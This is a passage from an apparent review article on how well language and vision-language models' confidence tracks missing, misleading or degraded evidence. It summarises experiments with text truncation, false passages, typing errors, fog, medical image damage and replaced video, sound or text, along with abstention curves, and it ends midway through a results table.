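van Buuren also singled out 148 questions that clearly depended on the passage. On these, accuracy fell to 0.05 while agreement stayed at 0.52. Agreement did respond, since it must have started at or very near 1, but it was a very poor estimate of the chance of being right.

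Entropy followed the loss of accuracy more closely, but this is partly because of how van Buuren chose the questions. Each question needed an entropy of at most 0.05 with the full passage and at least 0.5 without it. This rule guarantees that entropy rises when the passage is removed, and it excludes every biased case. With ten samples, it also caps agreement at 0.8 when the passage is missing.

On the full set of 400 questions, which is a fairer test, entropy had only a small advantage over agreement. With half the passage left, entropy explained 24% of the variation in accuracy and agreement explained 19%. Entropy also doesn't translate directly into a probability of being correct, so a user could rank answers by it but would need more data to set a threshold.

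The design has other weaknesses. The model dates from 2024, and sampling at a temperature of 0.7 makes the most probable answer even more likely, which inflates agreement. Cutting text from the end is also crude because the average at each length includes both questions that have lost their evidence and questions that have lost nothing relevant.

### Stated confidence with half the evidence

An older experiment used stated confidence and removed evidence more directly. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o questions with a supporting text, with about half of its sentences, or with no text. For science questions the text was an explanation, and for grade-school maths problems it was a worked solution. These are the results for GPT-4o, on samples of 200 questions:

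| Supporting text | Science: confidence | Science: accuracy | Maths: confidence | Maths: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 98.6% | 91.5% | 99.1% | 97.0% |
| About half | 94.8% | 82.0% | 96.0% | 77.4% |
| None | 92.5% | 73.0% | 92.4% | 24.0% |

Confidence fell at every step, but on the maths problems it fell by less than 7 points while accuracy fell by 73. A test that checked only the direction of the change would miss this gap. A 90% confidence threshold would have stopped few of the errors unless the confidence scores varied widely around these averages.

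The older GPT-3.5-turbo's confidence fell more, from 99.8% to 74.0% on the maths problems, while its accuracy fell from 95.1% to 7.8%. Its confidence was still 66 points above its accuracy.

### Adding hints one at a time

Researchers can also study this question in reverse, by starting with little evidence and adding more. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, using four open models, the smaller and larger versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. In one task, the model had to identify a city from hints about its continent, climate and other features. In another, it had to identify an object from answers to yes-or-no questions. The other two tasks used quiz questions whose clues get easier. The model guessed after every hint, and the researchers measured its confidence in that guess.

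They compared five measures:

- stated confidence
- stated confidence after written reasoning
- agreement among repeated samples
- P(true), the probability the model gives to "True" when asked whether its guess is correct
- P(sufficient), the probability it gives to the equivalent answer when asked whether the hints establish its guess as the only correct answer

A good measure should match accuracy at each stage and rise as hints accumulate. For the first requirement, the researchers grouped guesses by the fraction of the hints revealed so far and averaged the gaps between accuracy and confidence over the B groups:

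InfoECE = (1/B) Σ_b |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Ordinary ECE groups answers by confidence, while this version compares two curves along the evidence axis. Neither shows whether confidence separates right guesses from wrong ones.

They measured the trend with Kendall's τ, which is the number of pairs of turns in a conversation where confidence is higher at the later turn, minus the number where it is lower, divided by the total number of pairs. Confidences of 0.3, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8 give five rises and one fall, so τ is 4/6, or 0.67.

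Here are the results for the two larger models on the city task, where accuracy averaged 19% for Llama and 16% for Qwen over all turns. InfoECE is in percentage points:

| Confidence measure | Llama-3.1-70B: InfoECE | τ | Qwen2.5-72B: InfoECE | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | 66 | 0.17 | 67 | 0.53 |
| Stated after reasoning | 70 | 0.18 | 65 | 0.79 |
| Agreement among samples | 57 | 0.03 | 69 | 0.13 |
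| P(true) | 80 | 0.03 | 58 | 0.55 |
| P(sufficient) | 5 | 0.82 | 28 | 0.84 |

Only P(sufficient) did well on both requirements, and only for Llama. Qwen's stated confidence after reasoning rose steadily with the hints but differed from its accuracy by an average of 65 points. GPT-4o's confidence in the earlier experiment also moved in the right direction without matching its accuracy.

P(sufficient) did less well elsewhere. For Qwen2.5-72B on the yes-or-no task, its error was 46 points, compared with 42 for P(true). On the quiz questions, agreement among samples was usually the best calibrated measure. The design of the city and yes-or-no tasks may also favour P(sufficient). The researchers kept only conversations that ended when a guessing model was right and reported that no other answer fitted, so the hints become sufficient at the end almost by definition.

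A longer conversation might also raise confidence by itself. To check, Zhang and colleagues replaced a real hint with an exchange that added no information, such as asking whether this was a valid hint and answering yes. For Qwen2.5-72B on the city task, P(true) rose from 52% to 81% after a real hint and to 67% after an empty one, so about half the rise occurred without new information. Llama-3.1-70B's P(sufficient) tracked information much better, rising from 14% to 28% after a real hint and falling to 3% after an empty one. But Qwen2.5-72B's P(sufficient) fell in both cases, by about 13 points after a real hint and 12 after an empty one.

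The prompt format affected P(sufficient) even when the information was the same. Combining all the hints so far into one short summary changed accuracy by less than one percentage point on average, but it cut P(sufficient) on the yes-or-no task from 63% to 13% for the smallest Qwen model and from 35% to 15% for Llama-3.1-70B. This is another reason to keep the prompt format the same at every degradation level.

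### Missing evidence and misleading evidence

If we delete the opening year from the bridge passage, the reader has little reason to prefer any particular year and should be unsure. If we instead change 1931 to 1934, a reader who trusts the passage should be confident and will be wrong. On a signed axis, missing evidence moves the input toward zero, while misleading evidence moves it past zero.

High confidence in a wrong answer after a deletion therefore suggests that the model has not accounted for the missing text, whereas after a substitution it may be a reasonable response to a false source. If the input includes both dates, however, the conflict should lower the model's confidence unless there is a good reason to trust one source over the other.

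Many chatbots search a collection of documents and add the passages they find to the prompt, and some of those passages are irrelevant or false. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, tested how such passages affect the confidence that models state. They had another model write the passages so that they could control the mixture. In two open 8-billion-parameter models, when two false passages were added to a correct one, average confidence stayed close to its level with the correct passage alone, but accuracy fell. Adding two irrelevant passages raised average confidence.

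For Llama-3.1-8B, they also removed the correct passage. These are averages over four sets of questions, and the ranges cover different positions of the correct passage:

| Passages in the prompt | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Correct passage only | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| Correct passage and two irrelevant ones | 0.16 | 0.53–0.56 |
| Correct passage and two false ones | 0.45–0.53 | 0.43–0.60 |
| Irrelevant passages only | 0.27 | 0.74 |
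| False passages only | 0.78 | 0.42 |

With only irrelevant passages, Llama was overconfident, but its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones at least as well as with the correct passage. Its confidence was probably higher for answers it had learned in training. With only false passages, the AUROC fell below 0.5, which means wrong answers tended to have higher confidence than right ones. This makes sense if most wrong answers repeated the passages and the few right ones contradicted them.

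A recalibrated confidence threshold can still help when evidence is missing, but when evidence is misleading, raising the threshold may remove correct answers before wrong ones. Pooling both kinds of damage as noise could mean averaging AUROCs of 0.74 and 0.42, which would wrongly suggest that confidence carries little information in either case.

Contradiction isn't always so harmful. When Kim and colleagues added negated sentences to a complete worked solution, one for every two original sentences, GPT-4o was still 96% correct at 96% confidence. When they negated every sentence instead, GPT-3.5-turbo's confidence rose to 93%, from 74% with no solution, while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%. Against the same baseline, GPT-4o's confidence fell from 92% to 88% and its accuracy from 24% to 17%.

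### A single typing error

Typing errors usually leave the meaning of a message intact. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom and Weigang, 2026) tested whether they change the confident decisions of typed decision models. These models receive a question with a list of options and return a probability for each option, rather than writing text. Some also return a separate confidence score, but according to *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026), that score is just the top probability on another scale, so it adds no information.

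The models classified short requests to a voice assistant by purpose. Brom and Weigang searched 200 Portuguese requests for the typing error that most reduced the probability of the original choice. In Laya, an open model they had fine-tuned on this task, one such error changed 27.5% of the decisions, two changed 59% and three changed 77.5%. Among the changed decisions, the median probability of the original choice was 0.9999 before the errors were added.

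In one English example, misspelling "open temperature" as "open temprature" changed the model's choice from a weather query to playing music. With the correct spelling, its probability for the weather query had been 0.9993.

That median is not very surprising, because the fine-tuned model gave about 90% of its Portuguese decisions a probability of at least 0.97, so any selection of them would include many high values. The stronger evidence is that the original probabilities of decisions that changed after one, two or three errors overlapped across the whole range, so the original probability was a poor guide to how many errors it took to change a decision.

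Confidence is not always low once the error is in the text. In the English example, the new choice had a probability of 0.33, which a confidence threshold would catch. In two Portuguese examples, the new wrong choices had probabilities of 0.92 and 0.90.

Random errors are a better model of ordinary use, because real users don't look for the most damaging letter to change. Errors in 10% of the words lowered the fine-tuned Laya's accuracy on Portuguese requests from 97.3% to 94.4%. Thresholds set on clean text no longer worked at this error rate, even though the drop in accuracy seems mild.

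The researchers drew many calibration samples of clean requests and, from each, chose a probability threshold meant to keep accepted decisions at least 95% correct. Nearly all the thresholds worked on clean Portuguese requests. When the researchers damaged the requests with a mixture of typing errors, swapped words, and missing accents and punctuation, almost every threshold failed for the fine-tuned Laya. For Jev, a commercial model, 15% failed in Portuguese and 75% in English. If the probabilities had fallen in step with accuracy, more of the damaged requests would have dropped below the threshold, and the accepted decisions would have stayed about as accurate as before.

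### Accumulating scientific evidence

The experiments described so far used small, older or specialised models. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, October 2026) tested Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and an open Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters. Each model read a biological hypothesis, for example that a certain drug raises the activity of a gene in a line of cancer cells. It then saw up to 16 results from related experiments and gave the probability that the hypothesis was true.

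All the models gave the truth a higher probability as results accumulated. The two frontier models also ranked true hypotheses above false ones fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.74 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.75 for Opus 5. But their Brier scores were not significantly better than 0.25, the score for answering "50%" every time.

The paper calls the models underconfident, meaning that the probabilities they gave the hypotheses were too low. But a model that gives a true hypothesis a 10% probability is confident in the wrong answer. In signal detection terms, this is closer to a bias toward "no" than to low confidence.

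The bias may be partly sensible, because only about 9% of measurements in the raw drug data show a significant effect, whereas the researchers made half of the test hypotheses true. A model that expected most such hypotheses to fail would do badly on this test but might do well in a laboratory. Telling the models to start from a 50% chance that a hypothesis was true improved calibration a little but made their rankings worse.

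Analyzing single steps avoids much of this problem. Under Bayes' rule, a result should multiply the odds of the hypothesis by the Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the result is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. A model that moves from 50% to 80% confidence has raised the odds from 1 to 4, which is the right update for a result with a Bayes factor of 4.

Igoe and colleagues tested whether a model's steps were the right size without building an ideal Bayesian observer, which would require the correct Bayes factor for every result. If the steps are the right size, then among hypotheses that start at similar probabilities, those whose odds the model multiplies by 4 should have actual odds of being true four times higher than those whose odds it barely changes. The match is summarised by a slope β, which is 1 for steps of the right size and below 1 for steps that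 are too large.

Every model overreacted. For Qwen3 without reasoning, β was 0.13, so its steps were about eight times too large on the log-odds scale. A model with this β that moves from 50% to 80% should, on average, have moved only to about 54%. The frontier models had β values between 0.13 and 0.89, the value for a version of Qwen3 trained on the task.

Another test combined a supporting result with a refuting one. By the researchers' standard, the combined effect on the log-odds should equal the sum of the separate effects. For Qwen3 without reasoning, the two differed by a factor of almost six in the odds. This standard is more debatable, because results from related experiments can overlap, in which case even an ideal observer would not simply add their effects.

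### Why the results differ

| Study | Change to the evidence | Confidence measure | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| van Buuren | Passage cut from the end | Agreement among samples | gpt-4o-mini | Fell much less than accuracy |
| Kim and colleagues | Supporting text halved or removed | Stated | GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o | Fell, usually too little |
| Zhang and colleagues | Hints added | Five measures | Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 | Usually rose, seldom matched accuracy |
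| Liu and colleagues | Irrelevant or false passages | Stated | Open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters | Rose or barely moved when added to a correct passage |
| Brom and Weigang | Typing errors | Probability of the chosen option | Laya, Jev | Clean-text thresholds often failed |
| Igoe and colleagues | Experimental results added | Stated probability of a hypothesis | Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3 | Right direction, steps too large |

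The wording of the confidence question can matter more than the model. In every row of the city table, Llama-3.1-70B was given the same hints and made the same guesses, but its error was 80 points when it was asked whether the guess was true and 5 points when it was asked whether the hints were sufficient. Everything else was held constant, which isn't possible in comparisons between studies. A model may well detect that evidence is missing even when the usual confidence question doesn't reveal it.

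The results conflict on whether irrelevant text raises or lowers confidence, probably because the baselines differ. GPT-4o's confidence on science questions fell from 92.5% with no text to 86.1% with only irrelevant text. The *NOVA* models became more confident when irrelevant passages were added to a correct one, which kept the answer in the prompt. The models also differ in size, so confirming this explanation would require testing both designs on the same model.

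The studies of contradiction differ in their ratio of true to false text. GPT-4o handled one negated sentence for every two true ones, while the smaller models were given two false passages for every correct one. Following the majority would give the right answer in the first case and the wrong answer in the second.

Models change their beliefs too much in response to scientific results, but they lose too little confidence in an answer they have already given when supporting text is deleted. These findings concern different judgments, and both would occur in a model that responds strongly to a text's claims and weakly to how much evidence the text provides. The irrelevant passages and empty hints that raised confidence fit this explanation, but none of the studies tested it directly.

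The effect of using a newer model is the hardest to judge. The only study here that tested frontier models from 2026 asked about hypotheses and did not remove text from a passage, so we can't tell from it whether Opus 5 would be as overconfident as GPT-4o, whose confidence was 92% when its accuracy was 24%. Running the half-text experiment on a current model, with both the ordinary confidence question and the sufficiency question at every level of text removal, would separate the effect of the model from the effect of the question.

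## Does confidence fall as images, video or sound are degraded?

When images are degraded, confidence usually falls much less than accuracy, as it does with text. The reason is easier to see with images, because researchers can compare a heavily degraded image with a blank one.

### Fog

Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, made this comparison with simulated fog. They drew a red box around an object in each of 1,000 photographs and asked five open models with 2 to 5 billion parameters which of four things it was. The fog hid distant parts of a scene more than near ones. An object at distance z keeps this share of its contrast:

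t = exp(−3.912 z / V)

where V is the visibility. An object 10 metres away keeps 53% of its contrast when the visibility is 62.5 metres, and 8% when it is 15.6 metres.

Accuracy stayed near its clean level as visibility fell to 62.5 metres, then dropped steeply in thicker fog. The table compares the thickest fog (1.95 metres of visibility) to a uniform grey image. Confidence here is answer-logit confidence.

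| Model | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, thickest fog | Confidence, thickest fog | Accuracy, blank | Confidence, blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 99% | 25% | 81% | 26% | 82% |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 98% | 24% | 68% | 24% | 69% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 96% | 29% | 79% | 28% | 80% |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 85% | 25% | 38% | 25% | 38% |

In the thickest fog, the models were no more accurate than with a blank image, so they had no useful visual evidence left. Their accuracy was close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the wording of the questions gave away almost nothing about the answers. But for three of these models, confidence levelled off far above accuracy. Without that evidence, Qwen3-VL-2B still gave its most probable option a probability of 82%.

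Fauzan and Surya describe this as a lag. They compare the visibility at which accuracy has fallen halfway to its floor with the visibility at which confidence has done the same, and conclude that confidence falls later by a factor of at least 6.2. But they set the floor for confidence at 25%, so the halfway point is at most 62.5%. The result is better described as a high floor than a lag, because the three confident models in the table stay above 62.5% even with a blank image, and fog of any density is unlikely to bring them that low.

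Qwen3-VL-2B's confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones well in moderate fog. Its AUROC was 0.98 at 62.5 metres of visibility, 0.89 at 15.6 metres and 0.53 at 1.95 metres. The last value is close to the 0.50 that even an ideal observer gets when guessing. But Qwen was overconfident when visibility was poor. At 15.6 metres or less, in fog or simulated water, only 45% of the answers it gave with at least 90% confidence were right.

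The same model, Qwen3-VL-2B, could report that it couldn't see. When Fauzan and Surya added the option "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide", the model chose it for 85% of questions at 7.8 metres, but for only 53% when the option read "I don't know". The images were the same, so the wording must have changed the model's criterion or its understanding of the option. SmolVLM2 chose the longer option for every question in the thickest fog, but also for 96% of the clean photographs.

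In a yes-or-no version of the task, which asked whether the box contained a certain object, the confident models answered "No" to almost everything in the thickest fog, with 92% to 100% confidence. They were right about nearly all the false descriptions and almost none of the true ones, so their d′ was about zero. "No" may have meant that no such object was visible, which was true, but the scoring treats it as a claim about what is in the box.

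These models are small, but the experiment is also relevant to studies of larger ones that use ImageNet-C, a widely used set of image corruptions. Measured by retained contrast, its five fog levels correspond to typical visibilities of 110 metres down to 55 metres, where accuracy has barely begun to fall. A study that used only those levels would miss the denser fog in which confidence and accuracy diverge.

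### Forty models on damaged medical images

The largest study of models' confidence on degraded images also covers only the upper part of the curve. *MedQ-Deg* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) tested 9 commercial models, 21 open general models and 10 medical models on 24,894 questions about X-rays, tissue slides and five other kinds of medical image. For each of 18 kinds of damage, three radiologists chose a mild level that left the diagnostic features intact and a severe level at which diagnosis was difficult but still possible.

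The paper describes a collapse in accuracy, but its own figures show a modest decline:

| Model | Clean | Mild damage | Severe damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-78B | 74.0% | 72.5% | 68.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.4% | 69.9% | 65.2% |
| GPT-5 | 70.3% | 69.1% | 64.3% |
| Lingshu-7B (medical) | 69.7% | 67.5% | 61.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 61.0% | 58.9% | 52.5% |

Across all 40 models, severe damage cost between 3 and 9 percentage points.

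To measure confidence, the researchers asked each question ten times at a temperature of 1 and calculated the entropy H of the answers:

confidence = 1 − H / log K

where K is the number of options. Ten identical answers score 1 and an even spread over all the options scores 0. Between these extremes, the score is not a probability of being right. If a model picks one of four options seven times and each of the others once, its most common answer has a 70% share but its confidence score is only 0.32. This measure also shares the weakness of agreement in van Buuren's experiment, since a model that repeats the same wrong answer ten times gets full confidence.

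The researchers then subtracted accuracy from confidence and called the difference the calibration shift. It was positive for every model at every level and grew as the images got worse. Confidence therefore fell by less than accuracy, or didn't fall at all. But the two quantities are on different scales, so the size of that difference is hard to interpret.

### Is it a Dunning-Kruger effect?

Liu and colleagues call their result the "AI Dunning-Kruger Effect", after the tendency of people with limited ability to overestimate their competence. They define two versions.

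The first definition applies to a single model if its accuracy falls from the clean images to the severely damaged ones and its calibration shift does not shrink. A model whose accuracy fell by 6 points and whose confidence fell by 5 would show the effect, even though its confidence had followed most of the decline. The human comparison is also loose here. Only the model's input has changed, not its ability, so a closer analogy would be a good doctor who fails to notice that a scan is blurred.

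The second version compares two models, and applies when the weaker one has the larger shift. This is closer to the human effect, but it results partly from how the shift is calculated. If two models both had a confidence score of 0.9, and one was right 70% of the time and the other 40%, their shifts would be 0.2 and 0.5. The weaker model would show the effect even though both were equally confident.

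The models were also not asked to judge their own competence. Agreement among samples shows how consistently a model answers, not how it rates its own performance. "Overconfidence on degraded images" would be a more accurate name.

The design does not establish what causes the overconfidence. None of the three image levels is blank, so the results don't show how much of the remaining accuracy comes from hints in the questions, although the radiologists removed questions that could be answered from the text alone. *Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (2026) objects that the models could not abstain. The benchmark therefore can't measure an answering criterion. The paper also objects that the benchmark compares separate levels of damage instead of following individual cases as their images get worse.

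### Replacing video, sound or text

Models that take video, sound and text together can face contradictory as well as missing evidence. Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez (2026), in *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark*, built questions around 27 subjects, such as a barking dog or someone playing the guitar. People could recognise the subjects more than 93% of the time from the video, the sound or a written description alone. To answer, a model had to recognise the subject and recall a fact about it, such as how many strings a guitar has.

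The researchers replaced none, one, two or all three of these inputs with material about other subjects. Each question had four factual options and an option to abstain. For every case, human annotators decided whether the evidence still favoured one answer.

These results cover three of the ten models, tested without step-by-step reasoning on the set with AI-generated video and sound. The figures for one and two replaced inputs are averages over the possible combinations.

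| | None replaced | One | Two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5: correct | 97% | 91% | 71% | 60% |
| Confidence | 100% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| Abstains | 1% | 6% | 20% | 60% |
| Qwen3-Omni-Instruct: correct | 91% | 84% | 64% | 65% |
| Confidence | 95% | 91% | 87% | 81% |
| Abstains | 4% | 11% | 29% | 64% |
| VideoLLaMA2: correct | 91% | 84% | 68% | 16% |
| Confidence | 93% | 90% | 83% | 73% |
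| Abstains | 0% | 3% | 5% | 15% |
| Humans: abstention warranted | 0% | 0% | 1% | 98% |

With two inputs replaced, the ten models averaged about 61% accuracy. Mean confidence was at least 78% in each of the eight models whose confidence the researchers could measure.

Part of that gap comes from measuring confidence as the probability of the option the model chose, which may be to abstain. Gemini's 97% confidence with all three inputs replaced therefore includes many confident and correct abstentions. With two replaced, about two thirds of its errors were unnecessary abstentions, and only about 10% of all its replies stated wrong facts. VideoLLaMA2 is a clearer case of overconfidence because it rarely abstained. With all three inputs replaced, its confidence was 73% and its accuracy was 16%.

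The number of replaced inputs is also a crude measure of degradation, because accuracy depends on which input is left intact. The models averaged 80% correct with only the text intact, 69% with only the video and 36% with only the sound. People had recognised the subjects about equally well from all three, so the difference reflects how the models use each input, or the extra cues in a written passage.

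The answer options also supply some of the missing evidence. When two inputs are replaced, a model might receive a video of a guitar, the sound of thunder and a text about a dog. Annotators still judged almost all of these cases answerable, so the intact input must usually have been the only one that supported an option. When Al Nazi and colleagues removed the options for two versions of Qwen3-Omni, accuracy in these cases fell by more than 60 points, compared with 25 points when nothing was replaced. The 61% average is therefore a poor estimate of what the models could work out from the evidence alone.

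### What step-by-step reasoning changes

When the researchers asked the eight models to reason step by step, the confidence of six no longer changed with the level of degradation. For both versions of Qwen3-Omni, confidence was 100% at every level. Logits become extreme once a model has written out its argument, which is why Kumaran and colleagues cut Gemini's reasoning short. The 100% figures therefore don't show that reasoning made the models certain.

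Abstention rates give a better view of the effect of reasoning. Take the cases with all three inputs replaced as signal, the cases with two replaced as noise, and abstaining as the "yes" response. A positive c then means reluctance to abstain. The published rates imply these values:

| Model | d′, direct answer | c, direct answer | d′, with reasoning | c, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 | 1.05 | −0.37 | 0.72 | 0.34 |
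| Gemini 2.5 | 1.08 | 0.30 | 1.09 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.01 | −0.02 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 0.60 | 1.34 | 0.53 | 1.41 |

Reasoning made GPT-4o-mini much more likely to answer but hardly changed its sensitivity, meaning its ability to tell the two kinds of case apart. It also made Gemini 2.0 more likely to answer, but seems to have reduced its sensitivity somewhat. VideoLLaMA2 is strongly biased against abstaining and has the weakest sensitivity of the four, so lowering its criterion for abstaining would produce many unnecessary abstentions.

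The paper reports that reasoning improved abstention in eight of the ten models, measured by the average difference from the human abstention rate over the four levels. Gemini 2.0's difference shrank slightly, from about 21 points to 20, because it abstained less often when the evidence was sufficient. But its abstention rate with everything replaced fell from 81% to 51%, which is much worse for a user who mainly wants to avoid baseless answers.

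### Damage that leaves every input in place

Ordinary recordings get noisy or lose fragments, but are seldom replaced by recordings of something else. In *Modality Fault Lines*, Kang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 273 questions that combined text, sound and either video or a still image. They damaged each input in several ways, at severities of 10, 30, 50 and 70.

Different types of degradation had very different effects on accuracy at the same severity. At severity 70, missing or shuffled words, pixel noise, and muted or deleted stretches of sound each lowered accuracy by at least 7 points on average, while low resolution, defocus blur and distorted sound had almost no effect. A flat confidence curve would therefore be a fault only for the types that lowered accuracy.

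Annotators discarded damaged images, videos and sounds they could no longer interpret. They kept 96% of them at the lowest severity but only 64% at the highest, where they rejected 83% of the images with covered regions. This filtering keeps the questions fair but flattens the accuracy curve, because annotators remove more of the hardest cases as the damage increases. It also removes much of the range where the fog experiment found the worst overconfidence.

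The effects of damaging several inputs were not additive. When the picture had heavy noise, all 14 models did worse with mildly damaged text than with heavily damaged text. Kang and colleagues suggest that models may rely on the picture differently when the text is visibly broken. If models rely on text that still looks usable, overconfidence should peak at moderate damage, where the text has lost information but doesn't look unreliable. Comparing confidence on mildly and heavily damaged text, with the same noisy picture, would test this.

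### Predicting the effect of blur and crowds

Models show almost the opposite result when asked to predict how well they will do under a given condition. Kim and Moon (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, tested 27 open and 6 proprietary models. They showed each model three example questions with images at one level of damage and asked how many of 100 such questions it would answer correctly. They then compared the predicted drop in accuracy with the actual drop.

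| Condition | Open models analysed | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | 25 | 23 predicted too large a drop |
| Covered regions | 25 | 18 predicted too large a drop |
| More objects to count | 27 | All predicted too small a drop |

The models often predicted zero accuracy when images were blurred or partly covered, even though a model can still get some multiple-choice questions right by guessing. But 22 of the 27 models predicted nearly the same accuracy for pictures with 21 to 50 objects as for pictures with 1 to 3.

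One explanation is that models base their confidence on how damaged a picture looks. A blurred sign looks unreadable, while a sharp photograph of 40 people looks fine, even though the people are hard to count. That would produce both errors, but the experiment did not test it directly.

Newer proprietary models made more accurate predictions. On the four kinds of damage other than low resolution, the best predictor of how much a model's performance would drop was the average drop among other models. GPT-6.1 Terra's predictions were only 2 points less accurate than this average and Claude Sonnet 5.5's only 3, compared with 15 points for the average open model.

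The same study comes closer to testing a Dunning-Kruger effect than *MedQ-Deg* does, because the models had to judge their own ability. Of 26 open models, 23 overestimated their overall accuracy, with an average prediction of 84% and an average result of 72%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, among the strongest models tested, underestimated theirs by 18 and 12 points. But weak models would also look overconfident, and strong ones underconfident, if their predictions had little to do with their ability.

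### Pessimistic about a condition, confident in an answer

How can a model expect to fail on blurred images and still be confident in its answer to each one? A consistent observer couldn't do this. If it gives each answer a probability pᵢ of being right, the share it should expect to get right is the average of those probabilities:

expected accuracy = (1/N) Σᵢ pᵢ

If an observer reports 80% confidence in every answer but predicts that none will be right, at least one of the two figures is not what it really expects.

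The two figures can come from different judgments. Suppose a model can see the answer in a share s of the pictures and guesses on the rest with a success rate of g. Its accuracy is then

accuracy = s + (1 − s) × g

If there are no lapses, the psychometric curve gives a model's expected accuracy as s, the share of pictures it can read, plus its correct guesses on the rest. A model that is asked to predict its score but takes the question to be how many pictures it can read will report s and leave out the guesses. With four options and unreadable pictures, it will predict 0% and score about 25%.

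Answer-logit confidence involves no such judgment about the picture, because softmax only compares the options with each other. Their probabilities must add up to 1 even if the picture is blank. If one of four options leads each of the others by 2.5 logits, it gets a probability of 80%, whether the lead comes from the image or from a bias toward that option. So the same model could predict 0% accuracy, score 25% and have an average confidence of 80%. It would then be underconfident by 25 points in its prediction for the condition and overconfident by 55 points in its answers.

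The evidence for the two halves of this pattern comes from different experiments, one using fog and the other blur. A direct test would ask one model for both its predicted accuracy and its confidence in its answer at every level of blur, after telling it the success rate of random guessing. If its predicted accuracy then rose from 0% to 25%, the earlier prediction had only left out correct guesses. If its confidence in its answers stayed at 80%, that confidence would still conflict with the prediction.

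Confidence in individual answers may still contain information that the predictions lack. Kim and Moon averaged the probability that each of 16 models gave to its own answers at different resolutions. For each model, they then correlated this average with the part of the model's loss that the other models' losses did not explain. The mean correlation was 0.23 (95% interval 0.10 to 0.36), compared with 0.13 for the models' stated predictions, where the interval included zero. A confidence score can therefore be much too high and still show, to a modest degree, where a model loses more from lower resolution than other models do.

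In another test, the researchers used each model's predictions to choose the lowest image quality that would keep its loss of accuracy within a set limit. The open models' choices were on average 1.6 quality levels away from the best one, compared with 0.8 levels for choices based on the average losses of other models. A developer would therefore do better to measure the effect of image quality than to ask the model about it.

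## When the evidence runs out, do models abstain or confabulate?

Overconfidence does less harm if the model declines to answer. As the input degrades, the model gives fewer correct answers, and the three-outcome curves introduced earlier show whether wrong answers or abstentions replace them.

### What the three curves should look like

We can compare models with the two-choice observer with an answering threshold. Here are three versions of it as d′ falls from 4 to 0. The remaining replies are correct.

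| d′ | 80% threshold: wrong | Abstains | 55% threshold: wrong | Abstains | Always answers: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1% | 4% | 2% | 1% | 2% |
| 2 | 5% | 33% | 14% | 5% | 16% |
| 1 | 3% | 78% | 24% | 14% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 99% | 26% | 30% | 40% |
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 50% |

With the 80% threshold, nearly all the lost answers become abstentions. Wrong answers still rise slightly before they disappear. Their share is

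wrong = Φ(−d′/2 − L/d′), with L = ln[threshold / (1 − threshold)]

An ideal observer's rate of wrong answers peaks at d′ = √(2L), where L is the log odds of its confidence threshold. The peak rate is Φ(−√(2L)), which is 4.8% for an 80% threshold (at d′ = 1.67) and 26% for a 55% threshold (at d′ = 0.63). Since even an ideal observer gives wrong answers most often on partial evidence, only the height of the peak can reveal a fault. If errors are serious enough to justify an 80% threshold, an observer with a 55% threshold keeps answering after the evidence has become too weak.

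As the input degrades, the error rate of the observer that always answers rises to 1 minus the guess rate instead of peaking and then falling. That limit is one half here and nearly 1 for an open question, such as the year a bridge opened.

Another check doesn't require d′. A calibrated observer that answers only when it is more than 80% confident is wrong on fewer than 20% of the questions it answers, however bad the input.

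### One model, three shapes

*Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (October 2026) provides the fullest record of all three outcomes. The model had to grade retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease, diagnose skin lesions from pictures, and answer yes-or-no questions about radiology scans. Each image had 15 versions. Level 0 was clean, levels 1 to 13 added increasing noise or blur, and level 14 was a black image. Every question included an option to abstain, which the model was instructed to choose if it could not answer with confidence.

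The researchers took the model's answer from the logits of the option letters. They called an answer confident if the entropy over the options was below 0.30, which for two options means a probability of about 91% or more. The test included only questions that a model answered correctly and confidently on the clean image.

That requirement effectively eliminated two of the three open models. LLaVA-Med gave the same letter for nearly every image. Ovis2.5-2B abstained on all the clean retinas and nearly all the clean scans, and gave the same letter for the skin lesions. The main results therefore describe only MedGemma 1.5, a medical model with 4 billion parameters. It met the requirement on 33% to 59% of the questions, from which the researchers sampled 256 retinas, 346 lesions and 128 scans.

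These are its replies under increasing noise:

| Images | Reply | Level 0 | Level 4 | Level 7 | Level 10 | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinas | Correct | 100% | 27% | 5% | 4% | 0% |
| | Wrong | 0% | 38% | 18% | 7% | 0% |
| | Abstains | 0% | 35% | 77% | 89% | 100% |
| Skin lesions | Correct | 100% | 29% | 23% | 18% | 18% |
| | Wrong | 0% | 71% | 77% | 82% | 82% |
| | Abstains | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
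| Scans | Correct | 100% | 95% | 77% | 48% | 63% |
| | Wrong | 0% | 5% | 17% | 30% | 25% |
| | Abstains | 0% | 0% | 6% | 21% | 12% |

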